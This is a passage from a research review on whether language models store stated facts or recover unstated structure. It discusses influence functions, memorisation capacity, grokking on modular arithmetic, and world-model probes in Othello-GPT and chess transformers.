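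A probe can show that a town's position is present in a model's activations, but the position would look the same whether the model had inferred it from distances or learned it from the coordinates that many encyclopaedia articles give. Barenholtz's comparison with fixed word vectors shows how much word associations alone can provide, but not which of those associations a particular model learned from.

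### Taking documents away

The most direct way to find out what an answer depends on is to train the model without certain documents. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turned this idea into a definition. The counterfactual memorisation of a training example x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)],

where S is a random part of the training text that contains x, S′ is a random part that does not, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M measures how well a model does on x. If models that saw a sentence complete it correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, the score is 0.7. Researchers can train a batch of models on random parts of the text and reuse them for every example.

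A high score shows that the models needed the example. A low score is harder to interpret, because the models may have worked the content out or read it in another document. If a thousand pages state that Paris is the capital of France, each one scores about zero because the models can learn the fact from the others. Testing whether models can recover the fact would require removing every page that states it in any wording, which again requires a search for paraphrases.

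The other obstacle is the computation required. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) measured counterfactual memorisation for just 50 passages, training a new model for each one. This was feasible because their models had only 124 million weights, but retraining a leading model for each fact it has learned would be impractical.

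They therefore propose a test that takes less computation and uses only the finished model. It divides the probability of a passage's ending after its own opening by the ending's average probability after random openings. A low ratio means that the ending is likely after almost any opening, as with "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by". By this test, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences earlier methods classed as memorised were merely common. On the 50 passages, the ratio correlated fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (0.71).

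However, the test can misclassify endings that the model worked out. For example, "14 km" is likely after "The distance from Arden to Bexley is" and unlikely after most other openings, so the test would class the sentence as memorised even if the model had calculated the distance from a map.

### Estimating influence without retraining

*Influence functions* estimate what would happen if one removed a document, without training a new model. Let f be some output of the model, such as the loss on a particular answer. Removing document i from a training text of N documents changes f by approximately

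(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the direction in which the loss on document i rises fastest as the weights change, q is the corresponding direction for f, and H is a table describing how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction.

For example, a model with a single weight is trained on 20 reports of the distance from Arden to Bexley and learns their average, 14 km. One report gives 16 km. With a squared-error loss, the formula predicts that removing this report changes the average by (14 − 16)/20 = −0.1, to 13.9 km. The exact result is 264/19, or 13.89 km. But if all 20 reports give 14 km, the influence of each is zero, even though the model learned the distance only from these reports. Influence functions therefore have the same problem with repeated facts as deletion does.

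For a large network, H would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers have to approximate it heavily. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the output in more abstract ways. However, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which fits models' difficulty in reversing facts.

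In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. They contained the answer to two of the 40 mathematical questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one, although some answers to intermediate steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

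The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included the formula or code for it in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. The same documents also tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type. This is good evidence that the models did not look up these answers. It also makes the fraction harder to define, because the text states the procedure and the answers follow from it. A model that has learned the slope formula can give any number of answers that the text does not state, so counting answers could bring the fraction as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

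Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of only 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking every document in the training text for even one question would take about as much computation as training the model. They note that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

Chang and colleagues avoided sampling by training their own model, with 8 billion weights, on 160 billion tokens and searching all of that text. An ordinary keyword search found a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5 per cent of facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for their influence method. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on the retrieved passages, those from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as those from the keyword search.

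The model may have already learned all it could from plain statements of the facts by the time the researchers tested it, so we cannot conclude that it learned most facts from passages that do not state them. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happens with very common facts. They also found that the influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. So the greater abstraction that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models may not extend to simple facts.

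### Whether the estimates can be trusted

Influence estimates can also be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. One reason was the approximation of H, but a more basic one was that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. A later post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that deleting the fine-tuning documents that various methods had linked to a behaviour was often no better at removing it than deleting documents at random. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that only retraining gives the exact answer.

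Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, could retrain their models because these had only 67 million weights and learned from 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia. They studied 15 points of English grammar. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and "noticed herself" is not. They used hand-written filters to find the direct evidence for each rule, meaning sentences that contain the construction in question. They then ranked all sentences by influence and trained new models without the 60,000 most influential ones that were *not* direct evidence. For every point of grammar, accuracy fell further than when they removed similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

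Learning from indirect evidence is therefore real and measurable, at least for grammar in small models. The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure, while shared vocabulary explained little. Dai and colleagues also report how much of the most influential text was direct evidence, but these percentages do not give the fraction. Direct evidence made up 34.1 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one construction and less than 19 per cent for each of the other 14. Ten of the 15 constructions occur in fewer than 60,000 sentences, so direct evidence could not have filled the list for them. The percentages depend on the length of the list, which the researchers chose, and a sentence's place on the list does not show how much of the rule it taught.

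### How much a model can store

A different approach starts from the size of the model. If a model's weights can hold only a limited number of bits of memorised text, perhaps anything it has learned beyond that limit must be structure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random strings, which have no structure to learn and can only be memorised.

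Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the strings with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. As they trained on more strings, the saving rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight.

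This number depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts instead of random strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to its own family of transformers and got only about 0.8 bits.

Even the highest of these estimates is tiny compared with the training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store only about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can't contain a copy of its training text, but this doesn't show that it recovered the rest. It may never have learned most of the text, and much of what it did learn is spelling, grammar and stock phrases.

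For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate *unintended memorisation* from generalisation using a reference model, usually a larger one trained on more data. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 60, the smaller model has memorised 40 bits of it. Whatever both models can predict counts as generalisation. This split is useful for privacy because it isolates the information a model holds about a particular document. But it misclassifies the most widely stated facts for the purpose of this report, which concerns structure that the training text does not state. Both models will predict that Paris is the capital of France, so the fact counts as generalisation even though countless pages state it.

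The same experiments also show that reproducing a passage is weak evidence that a model stored it. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it word for word hardly more often than passages they had never seen. In a task such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, researchers can list every possible answer and check whether a network stores the answers or follows a rule, but nobody has such a list for text.

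### Sources other than the original text

Most of these methods trace a model's answers to text from the first and longest stage of training, but the models people use have been through several more. Ruis and colleagues generated answers with fine-tuned models but did not search the fine-tuning data for influences. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded test problems in Olmo 3's later training data too, and at least 49.5 per cent of one set of logic puzzles appeared there word for word. The developers have since corrected this.

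In later training, a model can learn an answer from rewards rather than from text that states it, and it is not obvious whether such an answer counts as stated, recovered or neither. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. If an older model deduces that Corley is 24 km from Denholm and writes this down, a newer model can read it in its training text. The distance then counts as stated for the newer model, so the newer model's fraction could fall even if it is better at deduction.

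### Where the text is wrong

On questions the training text covers, a model that copies the text and a model that tracks the world can give different answers only where the text is wrong. Suppose a guidebook misprints the distance from Corley to Denholm as 42 km and every other writer copies the mistake. The text also puts Corley 13 km and Denholm 15 km from Arden, so the two towns can't be more than 28 km apart. A model that copies will answer 42 km, while a model that relies on its map will give the true distance, 24 km.

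An answer of 42 would not prove that the model lacks a map, because people write 42. Asking how long the walk takes would be more informative. At 5 km an hour, a model that uses the map should give about five hours, and one that uses the guidebook should give more than eight. If the model gives the wrong distance but the right walking time, it has probably learned both the layout and the common mistake.

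Real examples are harder to use. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers to the passages that had most influenced them. When asked what language something called "Présent" is in, the model answered English instead of French, and one influential page repeated many times that an entry was "only available in English". That looks like a word association that overrode better evidence. But for 28.5 per cent of the wrong answers, one of the most influential passages supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

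A good test case needs a mistake that is common in the training text, a correct answer that can be inferred from other parts of the text, and no page that corrects the mistake. Famous misconceptions fail the last condition because many pages debunk them and a model can copy those pages. The seeds of the elliptic curves nearly meet all three conditions, but the model worked out the answer only when asked.

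Even a large collection of good cases would not give the fraction. Suppose a model gave the true answer in 70 of 100 cases where the common text is wrong. This would not show that it had worked out 70 per cent of everything else it knows. It may copy wherever its sources agree, which is most of the time, and calculate only where they conflict.

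## Small worlds where every fact can be listed

In a *controlled world*, the experimenter writes the rules and generates every training sequence from them, so there is no need to search for paraphrases or guess what a model has read. The experimenter can list all the facts, keep chosen ones out of training and check whether the model gets them right. The models are also small enough to retrain many times, on less text, on text with errors, or on a world with a different rule. Othello, chess and taxi routes offer some of these advantages, but the simplest example is a table of sums.

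### A table of 12,769 sums

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap around to 0 after 112. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input shows that 5 comes after 4.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest, a task they compared to filling in a Sudoku puzzle. The model answered nearly all the training items correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out items it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it became nearly perfect only after about a million. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Anyone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the model could only memorise, so a failure on held-out facts may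 just mean that training ended too early.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113 (about 3,830) and tested them on the other 8,939. Their main network memorised the training sums within about 1,400 passes through them, then learned to answer the held-out sums between passes 9,400 and 14,000, roughly. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network adds.

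The network turns the number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does the same with b, and combines the two:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, it then computes a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. Wrapping needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles.

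With a single value of k, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The main network added up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five components from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The network therefore uses this structure to produce its answers.

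Other training runs produced other values of k. This makes sense, because which symbol stands for 1 cannot be worked out from the table, just as north cannot be worked out from a text that gives only distances. If one multiplies every number in the table by 2, modulo 113, every sum is still true.

The network's test scores rose suddenly, but it had learned the trigonometric method gradually, between 1,400 and 9,400 passes. During that time, the memorised answers still spoiled its output for new sums. *Weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised part. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty, but Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay after much longer training.

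Networks can use the same method for multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents, so the multiplication table for these numbers is an addition table with the symbols renamed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found this method in a trained network. Earlier analyses had found only a dense mixture of frequencies because they used a tool suited to addition. Researchers can therefore miss a structure in a network if they look for it in the wrong coordinates. Researchers had also described two seemingly different methods for addition, the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of a single algorithm.

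### Counting what the network recovered

The training data contained 30 per cent of the table, and the trained network answers nearly all of the table correctly. If each entry counts as a separate fact, about 70 per cent of the facts it learned were not in the training data.

But a + b = b + a, so the training data may contain 60 + 17 when 17 + 60 is held out. The chance that a pair of different numbers is missing in both orders is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Sums of a number with itself have only one order, which slightly raises the number of entries missing in every order, to about 6,280, or 49 per cent of the table. The other held-out sums, 21 per cent of the table, appear in the training data in reverse order.

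Whether those sums count as stated depends on the learner as well as the arithmetic. One version of the network in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) combines the two numbers without regard to their order. A sum and its reverse are therefore the same input to that network, so the 21 per cent are not really held out. But if a language model has learned that a person composed a piece and can't name the composer when asked about the piece, the reversed fact is new to it.

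Someone who already knows that the table shows addition modulo 113, but not which symbol is which number, can work out the whole table from 112 well-chosen entries. Each entry gives one equation, and 112 entries are far less than 30 per cent of the table. For that person, the held-out sums are almost certainly deducible, and most of the training data is redundant. Without that knowledge, none of the held-out sums can be strictly deduced, because any entry the learner has not seen could be an exception. The sums then count as inferable content. Although the experimenter knows exactly what the training data contained and can check every answer, the recovered fraction still depends on the counting rule.

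Recovery also depends on how much of the table the network sees. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise from 10 or 20 per cent of the table, even after 40,000 passes. With 30 to 50 per cent they generalised late, and with 60 per cent or more they generalised immediately. Power and colleagues found a similar trade-off between data and training time in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training share was around 25 to 30 per cent, reducing it by one percentage point increased the time the network needed to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Recovery in these tables is therefore close to all or nothing, and the threshold depends partly on how long the experimenter trains the network.

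A short rule can be too hard to learn, as with the cellular automata. Power and colleagues' networks did not learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### False entries

Real text contains errors, and researchers can add errors to a table too. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on half of an addition table after replacing 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network learned the false answers and still got nearly all the held-out sums right. With enough weight decay, it gave the true sum even where the training answer was false, so it scored only about 65 per cent on the training data but 100 per cent on the held-out sums. These corrections are unusually clear cases of recovery, because copying would have reproduced the false answers. With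 too many errors or too little data, however, the networks only memorised.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, made up to 80 per cent of the training answers false. At that level, a network trained on half the table sees only about 1,280 true sums among 6,384. Its answers to new sums were poor, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, it answered nearly all of them correctly. They chose this filter because they knew what a solution looks like, so, as with a powerful probe, the filter itself might be supplying the structure. But addition works only if the waves for a, b and the answer line up, and the filter does not align them, so training must have done so. A more general method, which removes whole neurons and needs no knowledge of the rule, helped much less. If a language model has learned a rule that similarly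 doesn't show in its output, researchers who don't already know the rule may have no way to find it.

Random errors are easier for a model to filter out than consistent ones. Liu and Lu drew each false answer from the 112 wrong numbers with equal probability, so even with 80 per cent errors, the true answer was 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. People's errors, however, often agree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes language models trained on contradictory true and false statements. When the errors varied, a model with 86 million weights gave 59 per cent of the probability to the correct answer and the rest to the possible errors. When the false statements followed a single coherent rule, training did not filter them out, whatever the model's size. One would expect this of a model trained only to predict text, because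 consistent false statements are as predictable as consistent true ones.

### Programs whose steps are missing

Programs, unlike tables, have hidden states. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses Karel, a teaching language whose five commands move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five pairs of grids, from before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The examples never showed the hidden states, which are the grids between commands. After next-token training, a transformer with 350 million weights wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

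Jin and Rinard then tried to read the missing steps from the model's activations as it wrote each command. They fitted probes for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A flexible probe can compute these even if the activations only list the commands so far. To test for this, they changed what the commands mean, ran the same programs under the new meanings, and fitted new probes to the *same* activations. If the activations only list the commands, the new probes should be as accurate as the original ones. One version swapped left and right turns, and another changed all five commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. The table gives the average accuracy for the robot's current state, in per cent.

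| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest with the original meanings, so the activations contain something that fits the real language better than an altered one. But the two-layer probe still scored 76.1 per cent for a language the model had never encountered. Most of the probe's 82.3 per cent with the original meanings is therefore weak evidence about the model, and the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

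Those differences have other possible causes. When all commands change, four of the five turn the robot, up from two, which may make its direction harder for any probe to track. Swapping left and right avoids this problem but produced smaller differences. The model's input also includes the final grids, which the original meanings produced. A probe could use traces of these grids to guess the robot's state near the end of a program. Retraining the model on the altered language would be a stronger test, since the advantage should then move to the new meanings.

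These results bear on Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model received the grids as ordinary tokens, and its developers had not equipped it to interpret them.

### A layout from separate links

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on networks of up to 50,000 points, in which many paths of equal length run outwards from one central point. Some training items each gave one link between two points, and together they covered every link. Other items were questions in which the model was given the end point of a path and had to name the path's first point after the centre. The researchers left a quarter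 of the paths out of these questions, and the models reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on those paths.

The researchers found that the model had given similar vectors to all the points on a path, including points that never occurred together in training. To answer, it only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches that of the end point. If the model stored the links as a look-up table, it would have to follow up to ten of them backwards in a single step, without writing anything down. Such a chain should be extremely hard to learn, because nothing in the training items rewards the intermediate links.

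A look-up table scores a link between points u and v as Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary labels and the matrix W stores the links. A layout instead scores the link as Φ(u)·Φ(v), so the links determine where the vectors lie. Points several links apart then also get scores that reflect how close they are.

The layout formed even when the researchers trained the models only on single links. This is surprising, because a layout does not help to predict links that a look-up table already stores exactly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out three explanations. Lack of room is not the reason, because the same models can store the links as a table when their vectors are frozen. The layout is also not easier to find, since in small examples it took about a hundred training steps to form and the table took two. Nor is it a more compact description of these networks of links. In a simpler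 model, the researchers traced the layout to a tendency of training to favour the broadest patterns in the links, much like the slow waves that put the months in a circle. Why the layout forms in transformers is still unknown.

This finding complicates the idea that models recover structure only when it improves their predictions, because an inductive bias sometimes produces the structure anyway. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that the training task still affects the structure's form. It describes models trained on geometric tasks about cities with known coordinates. For most tasks, researchers could read the coordinates from the activations with a linear formula, but the shape of the layout varied from task to task, and it was more regular when models learned two tasks together.

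### Facts that follow in several steps

Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave their large networks every link in both directions. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) withheld such reversals, among other facts, from training. Their worlds have about a thousand states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. If L and R undo each other and L leads from state 1 to state 2, then R must lead from 2 to 1. Every withheld fact follows from the training facts and the world's rule.

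When the training sequences showed every intermediate state, models learned all the facts they saw and got almost none of the held-out ones right. Larger models and longer training made no difference. Models did much better when the researchers hid the intermediate states, so they had to predict where two actions in a row lead. Average accuracy then reached 96 per cent for three kinds of rule. However, no model learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

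The same contrast appeared in language models with up to 4 billion weights. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned them on family relations between renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. Two versions of the text gave the same facts, one in sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and the other in sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Accuracy on held-out grandparents was about 1 per cent with the first wording and 73 per cent with the second.

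Recovery also depends on how many rounds of inference a held-out fact requires. A fact that follows directly from the training facts takes one round, and a fact that can be inferred only after other held-out facts takes more. Models trained on pairs of actions got 95 per cent of facts right at one round, 49 per cent at two, 15 per cent at three and 5 per cent at four. Training on sequences of four actions raised the score for two rounds to 95 per cent.

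### A design for measuring recovery

Enlarging the country from twenty towns to 200, with 19,900 distances between them, would allow a fuller measurement. A program would place the towns at random on flat ground and write sentences about some of the distances. Fixing the layout takes at least 397 distances, or 2 per cent of the total. For each training text, the program would also calculate which withheld distances follow from the stated ones, so that a model is not penalised for failing to learn distances that the text leaves undetermined.

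The experimenter would then vary three things separately:

- coverage, from 1 to 90 per cent of the distances
- noise, by shifting every stated distance slightly at random
- false statements, by making some distances badly wrong, either independently or all in agreement with one false map

The text would also name a randomly chosen mayor for most of the towns. No learner can infer the missing mayors, so a model that names them correctly must have had access to the answers. Questions about which town lies furthest north would provide a similar check.

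Some right answers will come from knowing what distances are typical. To allow for this, the experimenter would train an identical network on a scrambled text that assigns the same distances to random pairs of towns. The experimenter would then calculate the recovered share with the same correction for guessing as in the test on drugs and diseases, using the second network's accuracy as the chance rate. If the model gets 70 per cent of the deducible withheld distances right and the second network gets 10 per cent, the share is 67 per cent. The experimenter has to fix the list of questions in advance, because adding comparisons between distances would change the result. The experimenter would also move one town, change only the stated distances that involve it, and retrain. If the model uses a map, its answers for that town's withheld distances should change to match.

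Researchers have tested several parts of this in other worlds. Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues varied how much of an error-free table the training data covered. Doshi and colleagues varied both coverage and the proportion of random false answers. Detkov and Thomson varied the number of training examples of a rule in a world where one action always has the same effect as two others in a row. Accuracy on withheld facts rose from 2 per cent with 31 examples to 24 per cent with 256 and 93 per cent with 922. Part of this gain came from a shortcut, because the training sequences could contain the two other actions from the same starting state. Without such sequences, accuracy in a comparable test fell from 92 to 50 per cent.

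The closest experiment that uses ordinary sentences is in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026). Its world has 32 people and 32 relations, which give 1,024 facts, such as who someone's trainer is. The researchers kept some of these facts out of the worked examples of reasoning but stated each one in its own sentence. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can reason with facts it has read, not whether it can recover unstated facts.

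None of these experiments varies coverage, noise and coherent falsehood together. Tables of sums can't include slight measurement errors, because even a neighbouring number is a wrong answer. Testing ten levels of coverage, five of noise and five of falsehood, with three runs of each combination, would mean training 750 networks, which is feasible if each has only a few hundred thousand weights.

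## Board games and street maps: finding the map inside the model

Board games and street networks are far larger than a table of sums, but their rules are still fully known. Two models dominate the argument about world models. One, trained on Othello games, predicts moves and is the usual example of success. The other, trained on routes through Manhattan, predicts turns and was long an example of failure.

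### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played, such as "E3", and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next square. The lists don't show the board, the discs' colours, or that E3 is next to E4.

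One version of this model, Othello-GPT, learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, the model's top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time. After training, the rate was 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 0.01 per cent for the random version. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every random game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained again. The new model predicted an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had not seen.

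They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small two-layer network got only 1.7 per cent wrong. On an untrained network, this more flexible probe did hardly better than a linear one, which suggests that it was not simply computing the board itself.

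*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two. As with the multiplication tables, researchers had looked for the structure in the wrong coordinates. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right.

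A probe's score means little without knowing how well one could do without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes the measure

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the best score from some simple part of the input and the ceiling is the best score from all of it. In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent. With that as the floor, the linear probe covers 35 per cent of the distance with colour labels and 99 per cent with "mine" and "yours".

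To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06, although no training game could have contained such a board. Nanda and colleagues did equally well by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense used here, a representation of the board that it uses to choose moves.

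### Many local rules

An ordinary program would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't make 60 updates one after another. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves at once.

It seems to do this partly with rules that each cover a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that an earlier team had found. Its rule is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is often right, but A4 may have been legal because of discs in another direction, in which case B4 and C4 keep their owners. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

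Singh and colleagues looked for more such neurons by fitting a *decision tree*, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to each one. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose trees described a particular pattern of discs. When that pattern made a move outside the centre legal, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways of finding the move.

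The model also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board representation does. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rough check is often enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model uses the shortcuts alongside its board representation.

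Othello-GPT can have both a world model and a bag of rules of thumb, though some researchers conclude that it has only the rules. Many of the rules that Singh and colleagues found take the board as their input. "This square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine" is the official rule of Othello applied to one line. A network that checks every line at the same time will contain many rules like this. They would be evidence against a world model if they often contradicted each other and made the model represent the board incorrectly, but this rarely happens in the version trained on random games.

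### Several games in one model

The result holds for several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board. Their unsupervised method matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Text describes many situations with different rules, so Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers on two games at once. One pair was Othello and a copy of Othello with the squares' names scrambled. The directions representing the two boards inside the model had almost no similarity (0.03, where 1 is identical), but a single rotation raised it to 0.98. The best rotation raises the similarity of random directions to only 0.68. The model had therefore learned the same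 board twice, under two sets of names.

Another pair consisted of ordinary Othello and a variant that flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The model mostly used one shared representation of the board, and a probe fitted to one game could edit that representation in the other almost as well as the other game's own probe. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers that respond to squares where the two boards would differ. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello got 48 per cent of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering those components raised this share to 68 per cent or lowered it to 1 per cent.

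The model did not keep track of a second board when doing so had little benefit in training. In a third variant, trapped discs disappear and far more moves are legal, so after 12 moves hardly any of the variant's 20 million training games were still legal in ordinary Othello. On the few move lists that were legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the variant's board with about 67 per cent.

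### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A model can also be right nearly all the time and still fail against an opponent who searches for its mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this in chess. They call a model *sound* if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 transformers on random games, games between chess programs, or games between people. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data picked legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time.

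The researchers then played White against each model. At every turn, their program chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Starting from 1,000 openings, the program forced a next-token model trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move 97 per cent of the time. For a model trained on 16 million human games, the rate was just under 40 per cent, but it rose to 86 per cent when the games began with 60 random moves.

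Balogh and Jelasity also argue that most of the models do not use the board that a probe reads from them. Choosing White's moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible was often no better at making a model play an illegal move than choosing them at random. When this strategy did produce an illegal move, the decoded board usually showed that the move was illegal. The directions in the activations that would improve the decoded board were also nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the next move.

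This is weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT. The probes read only the last layer, which mainly produces the move, and a network could use the board in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last. In Othello-GPT, the two-layer probe was less accurate at the last layer than at the one before. Also, when the model makes an illegal move from a correct board, the error may lie in the step from board to move. Editing the board in the middle layers would be a more direct test.

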